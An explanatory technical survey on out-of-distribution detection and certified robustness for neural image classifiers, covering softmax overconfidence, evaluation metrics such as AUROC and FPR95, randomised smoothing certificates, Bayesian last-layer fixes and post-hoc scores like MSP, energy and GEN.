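# Out-of-distribution detection and certified robustness for neural classifiers

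## Background: unfamiliar inputs, perturbed inputs and what a certificate proves

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of an aeroplane given to a network trained only to tell cats from dogs. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's output will stay the same under any change to the input up to a stated size.

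### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Most of the network's layers turn that list into a shorter one, the features, which summarise whatever helped to separate the classes during training. A final layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit. With $K$ classes there are $K$ logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

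$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a picture yields the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 4, its probability rises to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that modest changes in the logits move the probabilities a great deal because the exponential grows so fast. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, since only the gaps between them matter. Subtracting 5 from all three original logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a picture with weak evidence for every class can get the same probabilities as one with strong evidence for every class.

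The probabilities cover only the known classes and add up to 1, so one of those classes always gets the highest probability and the answer can never be "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) traced the problem to this closed design and considered the obvious fix, an extra class called "other". That class helps with whatever miscellaneous pictures the developers thought to collect, but nobody can collect examples of everything. The closed design suits test data that come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption, and deployed systems routinely violate it.

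### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for detectors, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed their own. They define a new distribution as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of the new distribution and practically none of the training distribution. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals. The definition is strict enough to exclude a population of half aeroplanes and half ordinary training-style cats for a cat–dog classifier, although a detector, which in practice judges one input at a time, should reject the aeroplanes.

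Distributions can differ in two ways that call for opposite responses. Semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never learned. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, so $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples from street scenes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a vision system that never learned bicycles, while familiar kinds of object seen at night are a covariate shift.

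The literal definition of OOD also covers the night scene, but most detection benchmarks count covariate-shifted images as ID, because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should label it as one. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, states explicitly that the aim is to find semantic shift. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows exceptions, such as in medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to decline to classify anything that differs from its training data, including scans that look unfamiliar but show a familiar condition.

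The two kinds of shift can also be hard to tell apart. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat. If the network has in effect learned to separate "animal" from "vehicle", the cat is an unfamiliar example of a known class. If it has learned "dog", the cat belongs to a new class. They also note another usage, in which an input is ID when the model classifies it correctly and OOD otherwise, so a misclassified photograph of an ordinary dog is OOD. Results from the two usages are not comparable.

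Within semantic shift, researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of objects in ten classes, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it also shows a single object, while a handwritten digit is far-OOD. Sources define the boundary differently. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses semantic or visual closeness, whereas *COOkeD* reserves "far" for inputs that add a covariate shift to the new class. ImageNet-1k's thousand classes allow no clear semantic division, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors do worse on the "near" sets partly because the sets were sorted this way.

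### Measuring a detector with AUROC and FPR95

A detector computes a detection score $s(x)$ for each input, with higher scores meaning the input is more likely ID, and accepts the input as ID if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$. The simplest choice of score is the largest softmax probability. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, if one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time.

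Two other measures, AUROC and FPR95, are the most widely used. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It is 50% for a detector that guesses at random and 100% for a perfect one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

An example with invented scores shows how AUROC and FPR95 differ. Suppose eighteen of twenty ID images score above 0.80 and the other two score 0.55 and 0.30, while five OOD images score 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. That makes 100 ID–OOD pairs. The ID image has the higher score in all 90 pairs that involve the top eighteen, in three of the pairs that involve the image at 0.55, and in two of the pairs that involve the image at 0.30, so AUROC is 95%. Accepting nineteen of the twenty ID images requires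 a threshold of 0.55, which also accepts two of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%. If the ID image at 0.55 had scored 0.79 instead, FPR95 would have dropped to zero, while AUROC would have risen only to 97%. FPR95 changes more because it depends on the few ID images that score worst, while AUROC averages over all pairs.

FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive, so the convention needs checking before anyone compares figures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the invented scores, a threshold that catches all five OOD images also flags two of the twenty ID images, so FPR95 is 10%, compared with 40%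 under the other convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that AUROC, by contrast, stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed.

The performance of real detectors varies just as widely with the choice of test set. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on one strong ImageNet classifier. The best detector for each test set had an FPR95 of 1.2% on photographs of plants and 65.0% on 655 pictures that earlier annotators had mistaken for ImageNet classes. One of those pictures showed a Denison barb, a small fish, that had been labelled "electric ray".

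### Small changes, measured by a norm

Unfamiliar inputs usually arise by accident, but an adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ chosen to alter the model's output. The network receives $x+\delta$ instead of the input $x$, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Yang and colleagues' survey classifies the resulting images as a covariate shift, which fits because the object in the picture has not changed.

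"Small" needs a measure, and two are standard:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A robustness figure is close to meaningless unless it states the norm used to measure changes to the input. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate an ℓ2 length of 1.0 for pixel intensities that run from 0 to 255, with 255 counted as one unit. A change of that length can alter one pixel value by 255, ten by about 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by 8 at once. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 12.

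### Surviving an attack and having a proof

The natural way to test a defence is to attack it by searching for a harmful $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues stress that a failed search shows only that a particular attack found nothing. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests.

A certificate makes a claim about all perturbations at once. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a radius $r$, it proves that

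$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r.$$

The certified radius of an input is the largest $r$ that a method can prove for it. No attack within that radius can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

A toy classifier with two inputs illustrates the difference. It outputs "cat" when $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. At the point $(3, 1)$, the expression equals 8. An attacker who changes only one coordinate must lower $x_1$ by 2.67 or $x_2$ by 2 to reach the boundary, and might wrongly conclude that no change shorter than 2 can flip the label. For a linear rule $w^{\top}x + b$, the exact ℓ2 distance to the boundary is $|w^{\top}x+b|/\|w\|_2$, which here is $8/5 = 1.6$. A diagonal step slightly longer than 1.6 can therefore flip the label, but no step shorter than 1.6 can. In the ℓ∞ norm, the radius at the same point is only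 $8/7 \approx 1.14$, because both coordinates may change by the full amount.

Deep networks have no such formula, and most certification methods for them are conservative, meaning they sometimes fail to prove a claim that is true. A low certified radius is therefore not evidence that an attack exists. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) relate certificates to attacks through the distance to the nearest differently labelled input. A certificate gives a lower bound on that distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound.

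One way to obtain certificates uses random noise. Gaussian noise with noise level $\sigma$ adds an independent random number to each coordinate, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The normal distribution function $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with $\sigma = 1$, falls below $z$. For example, $\Phi(0) = 0.5$, $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and $\Phi(2.33) \approx 0.99$. The inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back to $z$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

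The toy classifier still answers "cat" with probability $\Phi(1.6) \approx 0.945$ when noise with $\sigma = 1$ is added to the point $(3, 1)$. An observer who knew that the rule was linear and that 94.5% of noisy copies kept the label could recover the exact distance to the boundary, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.945) \approx 1.6$, without seeing the weights. Randomised smoothing extends this inference to networks of any architecture by certifying the majority answer under noise.

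### Three tasks, and a certified mistake

Flagging an unfamiliar input, keeping a label stable around an input and keeping accuracy high on a new population are separate problems, though the word "robust" is used for all three. Flagging is a decision about one input, such as whether the cat–dog classifier should label a particular picture at all. Stability concerns one input and its neighbourhood, such as whether any slightly altered version of a cat photograph would be labelled "dog". Accuracy on a new population is an average over many inputs, such as pictures from a different camera or scans from a different hospital.

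Success at one of these can even interfere with another. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments of Yang and colleagues, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged, but the picture's ranking fell by 38.4% under ViM and 39.6% under ReAct, two modern detectors. A detector with a strict threshold could therefore have rejected the picture even though the classifier handled the covariate shift.

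A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, which is easily mistaken for proof that it is correct. The inequality in a certificate compares $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(x)$ and does not involve the true label. In the toy example, the point $(3, 1)$ has a radius of 1.6 whether it represents a cat, a dog or an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, warn that a cat–dog classifier may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. If that label is also stable under noise, smoothing will certify it.

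Attackers can also deliberately produce images whose wrong labels are certified. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the ℓ2 ball around the altered image in which the classifier provably keeps predicting the wrong class. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made natural-looking changes larger than the certified radius and obtained mislabelled images with certificates of their own. Those certificates correctly guaranteed that small further changes would not alter the wrong label.

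Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a test set has three pictures: a dog labelled "dog" with radius 0.8, a second dog labelled "dog" with radius 0.3, and a cat labelled "dog" with radius 1.1. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is one in three, because the second dog's radius is too small and the cat's label is wrong, even though its radius is the largest. Test sets for certified accuracy contain only known classes, so a picture from an unknown class, such as an aeroplane, would not be included in the calculation.

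## Why classifiers are confident on inputs they were never trained on

A classifier trained on cats and dogs has no "neither" class, but it could assign a picture of an aeroplane 50% cat and 50% dog. A threshold on its confidence, meaning its largest softmax probability, would then reject the picture. Instead, trained networks often assign most of the probability to one class. For some inputs this happens because the network's geometry turns very large inputs into very large logit gaps. For photographs, the more common reason seems to be that unfamiliar objects share the features that distinguish the familiar classes from each other.

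### Scaling an input up

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay on, such a network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row per class. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

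Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for large inputs. Suppose that no region's $V$ contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a scaling factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ for which

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

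and the probability of that class tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The proof follows the ray $\alpha x$ from the origin through $x$. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot re-enter a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^{\top}x + a_k - a_j$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k^{\top}x$, its gap to every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

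The simplest example is a classifier with one input $x$ and two classes, whose logits are $x$ and $-x$. Its confidence for positive $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at $x=1$ and 0.99995 at $x=5$. If all the training data lay between $-1$ and $1$, the classifier would be much more confident at $x=5$, far outside that range, than at any training input. Dividing every logit by a constant, known as temperature scaling, only moves the problem to larger inputs. With a divisor of 10, confidence at $x=5$ falls to 0.73, but at $x=50$ it is again 0.99995.

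"Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest $v_k^{\top}x$, such as $x=0$ in the example. The condition on rows is also mild. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output were constant anyway. The condition does fail in any region where every unit in the last hidden layer is off, because all rows of $V$ are then zero and only the biases, the constants added at each layer, reach the output.

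A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes uncertain far from its training data. It computes each logit as a weighted sum with one term $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|_2^2}$ for each training point $x_l$, which shrinks toward zero as $x$ moves away from $x_l$. Hein and colleagues proved that the network's class probabilities are all within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$, where $A$ bounds the differences between the classes' weights. With two classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.5 is enough.

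The theorem does not cover smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is standard in transformers, but GELU networks can also grow without bound. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$, and the outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but these networks contained units facing opposite ways, which produced the growth on each side. The networks predicted a number and had no softmax, but logits that grow in this way would produce the same overconfidence.

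### What bounded pixels rule out

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. If the brightest pixel is at 0.8, the largest possible factor is 1.25. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, add that scaling up is the obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional plot but an odd way to make one from an image, since it is unclear whether a handwritten digit with brighter ink should count as OOD.

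Scaling can still produce high confidence on meaningless images when pixel values are kept within the permitted range of 0 to 1. For images of random noise, Hein and colleagues found the smallest scaling factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They then clipped the scaled images to the permitted range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received more than 95% confidence. The theorem does not explain this result, because the clipped images are no longer scaled copies of the noise. At a factor of 8, for example, clipping leaves about seven pixels in eight at full brightness.

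The results are less extreme without any scaling. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test images, 83% on smoothed noise and 80% on house numbers. Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to separate them reliably from the test images, with an AUROC of 85% for house numbers.

Unlike pixel values, some inputs have no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow, such as a fixed brain scan paired with an increasingly late date. The fixed coordinates add a constant to the first layer's bias, and the original argument applies to the rest. In the paper's experiments, outputs reached their limiting form at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed time points.

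### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Pearce and colleagues point out that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC between 75% and 99% on common benchmarks, and that methods designed to do better typically add only 1 to 5 points. They explain this partial success by treating the network as a filter that keeps the distinguishing features of the known classes and discards everything else. An unfamiliar image usually triggers those features weakly or in unusual combinations, and both tend to lower the confidence. Under simplifying assumptions, including final-layer weight vectors of length 1 spread evenly in direction, the confidence is

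$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\|h\|_2\left(\tfrac{1}{K-1} + c\right)\right)},$$

where $h$ is the feature vector and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and the nearest class's weight vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 and cosine 0.9 gives a confidence above 0.999. Length 4 and cosine 0.5 give 0.56.

To test the filter idea, researchers trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each class were noisy but had visible traces of the corresponding digit.

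The filter fails when an unfamiliar image produces features like those of a familiar one. Suppose a toy classifier receives three pixels and computes two features, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Its cat logit is $5h_1 + \ln 0.7$ and its dog logit is $5h_2 + \ln 0.3$. The input $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ gets 99.2% for cat. So does $(0.9, 0.1, 1)$, even if the third pixel was dark in every training image. The network ignores that pixel because it never helped to tell cats from dogs. The two inputs have identical features, so no score computed from those features can separate them. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap, and it is how a classifier can confidently label an aeroplane a cat. In one of their examples, a network trained on some classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, confused ankle boots with digits.

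The softmax step can also discard information later, and that loss is easier to repair. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images that a network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, although it ranked the second image's true class 27th. A score computed from the overall level of the logits was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

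Pearce and colleagues measured how much overlap matters compared with extrapolation, where OOD features land in regions of higher confidence than the training data. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. One detector scored each input by the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Another fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and scored each input by its density under that mixture. They attributed the density score's improvement over entropy to extrapolation and its remaining errors to overlap.

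| Training set | AUROC of entropy score | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap is a larger source of loss than extrapolation on average and on the three sets of colour photographs, but extrapolation is the larger source on the two simplest datasets. The method is biased because it would count a poorly fitted density as overlap. The extrapolation column also includes losses from ID images that are ambiguous between two known classes.

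In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet on satellite, cancer, pet, flower and bean-leaf images. The density score then reached almost 100% AUROC. They credit pre-training, which teaches a network more varied features. But the datasets also changed, and satellite images are very easy to tell from flowers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

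Theory from 2026 links overlap to neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and those points spread out evenly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a particularly severe loss of feature directions in networks trained on a single domain, and *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression makes a network insensitive to simple geometric structure in unfamiliar inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tested tighter clusters directly by training with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls features towards their class centre, and found that it worsened OOD detection.

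These results complicate the account by Pearce and colleagues, who found the same even spacing helpful. When they froze a small network's final-layer weights in various arrangements, every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on three digit classes, but of the frozen arrangements, only even spacing gave a high AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing. Even spacing enlarges the region of low confidence between classes, but tight clusters may discard the details that would have put an unfamiliar input there. The newer papers have not settled how these effects balance, and they disagree about earlier work that rescaled features to a fixed length. *Don't Collapse Your Features* says that rescaling improved detection by bringing on collapse early, whereas *Beyond the Class Subspace* presents it as a partial cure for the harm that collapse does.

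### Drift towards the best constant guess

Some networks become less confident as their inputs become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often approach what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the single answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

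$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training labels. If a network were trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs, its predicted probabilities would drift towards 70% cat and 30% dog.

The experiments covered eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and a transformer. The shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin photographs from other countries and product reviews by other users. The measure of shift was how well a simple model could be trained to tell the test set from the training data, with 0.5 meaning indistinguishable and 1 meaning perfectly separable. The further a test set had shifted, the closer the average output came to the constant. In regression models that predict both a value and its spread, the predicted spread grew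 with the shift, so the effect is more than a general shrinking of outputs.

In the proposed mechanism, training features lie mostly in a few directions, and the weight matrices learn to respond mainly to these. A shifted input's features lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks at each layer until the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also computed the output from the biases alone and found it close to the constant solution. For a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, they proved that training favours weight matrices with almost a single active direction, so unfamiliar features can easily vanish.

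Designers can exploit the drift by choosing the constant answer. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 model predicted the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a model that drifts towards predicting the average rewards will abstain. The model abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier under the same reward scheme never abstained.

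They also report exceptions. Adversarially perturbed digits produced larger features than the originals and moved outputs away from the constant. Speckled "impulse" noise on photographs of faces had the same effect in a model that predicts age. The predicted ages rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the model treated the uneven texture as wrinkles, which would be a case of feature overlap.

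The toy cat–dog classifier shows how one network can behave in all these ways. Multiplying $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ by 10 keeps the pattern but strengthens it, and confidence rises from 99.2% to almost 100%, as the theorem of Hein and colleagues requires. Fading the same image to an even grey, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, removes the pattern, so both features become zero and the biases give exactly 70% cat and 30% dog. Lighting up only the third pixel has no effect on confidence. Confidence therefore depends on how an input differs from the training data, which distance alone does not determine.

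Rocha and colleagues reconcile the theorem with the drift slightly differently. They argue that only networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers can show unlimited growth, and note that softmax outputs cannot diverge. That explains the contrast with regression, but the theorem is about softmax outputs approaching 1, so the direction of the change remains the better explanation for classifiers.

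Drift towards the constant also gives only limited protection against overconfidence. The experiments measured averages over whole test sets, so the classifier may still have been highly confident on individual images. They tested covariate shift, with familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, whereas the detection benchmarks of Pearce and colleagues introduced new classes. The constant guess can also be confident, since if 95% of the training images are cats, it gives "cat" a probability of 95%.

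### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions they produce. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below 1 far from the data. If those weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the averaged probability of one class is approximately $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

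$$z = \frac{\mu^{\top}h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,h^{\top}\Sigma h}}.$$

As the input is scaled up by a factor $\alpha$, the features $h$ eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The numerator of $z$ and the square root in its denominator then grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off. Its limiting magnitude is at most $\|\mu\|_2/\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

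In the example with logits $x$ and $-x$, the gap is $2x$, so $\mu = 2$ and $h = x$. With a weight variance of 1, confidence is 0.84 at $x=1$ and 0.95 at $x=5$, and it never exceeds 0.961, which is still high. Raising the variance to 25 lowers the ceiling to 0.65, but it also lowers confidence to 0.65 at $x=1$, where the training data are. The variance therefore needs tuning, and Kristiadi and colleagues tuned it to give high confidence on ID images and low confidence on random noise.

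They obtained the distribution with a Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its covariance from the curvature of the loss there. This needs no retraining, and in the two-class formula it leaves every predicted label unchanged. On noise images scaled by 2,000, a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, and AUROC rose from 10.9% to 100%. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 without the approximation and at least 100 for versions that applied it to every layer. The exception was the MNIST network, whose confidence on scaled noise stayed at 99.9% with the last-layer method and fell, to 55.6%, only with one of the all-layer versions.

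The gains on real images were much smaller. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4%. The formula depends on the input only through $h$, so inputs with the same $h$ still get the same answer.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers removed the remaining confidence at infinity by adding a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows like $\alpha^3$ far away. The denominator of $z$ then outgrows the numerator, and every class's probability tends to $1/K$, for any number of classes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared methods for two-class problems and found that all the fully connected ReLU models gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while Gaussian processes, which do not use a fixed set of features, stayed around 0.5.

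Another approach keeps the network but scores inputs by the density of their features instead of by softmax confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem that starts from the same ray and final region. For almost every input, the features grow without bound along that ray, so their density under a distribution fitted to the training features tends to zero, while softmax confidence rises to 1. The theorem requires the density to have bounded derivatives and each region's matrix to have independent rows. The rows cannot be independent if there are more features than input coordinates. The density score also cannot distinguish between two inputs with identical features.

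## Choosing a detection score and setting its threshold

Post-hoc scores use a trained classifier without retraining it. They can draw on its class probabilities, logits, features or response to a slightly altered input. Some signs in the formulas below differ from those in the original papers so that higher scores indicate ID inputs.

### Scores from probabilities and logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, is useful as a detection score only to the extent that it ranks in-distribution inputs above out-of-distribution ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, the average MSP was 91%, but MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90% because most digits scored even higher. A seemingly strict threshold of 90% could therefore accept much of the noise.

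MSP fails on ordinary images when classes look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes often splits probability among several similar ones. Suppose a dog that could be either of two breeds gets logits 10, 10 and 0, while an unfamiliar object gets 4, 1 and 0. MSP is 0.50 for the dog and 0.94 for the object, so the dog is wrongly ranked as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

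Their alternative, the maximum logit $\max_k z_k$, gives 10 for the dog and 4 for the object. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, it raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are easy to tell apart, AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. The maximum logit also suits networks that give one picture several labels, because their output probabilities need not sum to 1.

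The energy score combines all the logits:

$$s(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T},$$

usually with the temperature $T$ set to 1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the name from physics, where the energy is the negative of this quantity. At $T=1$ the score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\ln K$, so it behaves like a maximum logit that also counts the runners-up.

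Two images with the same gaps between their logits show what softmax discards:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.9988 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 4, −3, −4 | 0.9988 | 4 | 4.00 |

The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score at $T=1$. The subtraction cancels the overall level of the logits, so these two images, which differ only in that level, have the same MSP. Liu, Owens and colleagues found a similar real pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, with MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing MSP with the energy score lowered the network's average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, although AUROC on pictures of textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

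They argue that training raises the energy score of ID images because it raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum. But shifting all of an image's logits equally changes its energy score without changing its training loss, so the loss does not determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on. Whether ID images end up with a higher level depends on the network. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) compared scores on several ImageNet classifiers. Switching from MSP to energy raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 94.9% for a vision transformer but lowered it from 78.0% to 71.3% for ResNet-50-D, a convolutional network.

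Some classes also tend to have large logits. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. Suppose those averages are 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 3 for truck. An image with logits (5, 0, 3) has an energy score of 5.13 and one with logits (0, 0, 5) has 5.01, so the two appear almost equally in-distribution. After the subtraction, the scores are 5.01 and 2.24, because the second image's truck logit is only 2 above the truck average.

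The generalised entropy score (GEN) goes back to the probabilities but looks beyond the largest. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, it is

$$s(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{(j)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(j)})^{\gamma}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Liu, Lochman and Zach chose $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the GEN score very sensitive to small departures from full confidence in one class. When the top class has a probability of 0.99, the score is −1.26 if one other class holds the remaining 0.01, but −5.64 if ten classes hold 0.001 each. MSP is 0.99 in both cases. The same sensitivity amplifies noise. A class with a probability of one in ten billion still contributes 0.1 to the sum, and 900 such classes would outweigh the rest, so with a thousand classes GEN uses only the top 100.

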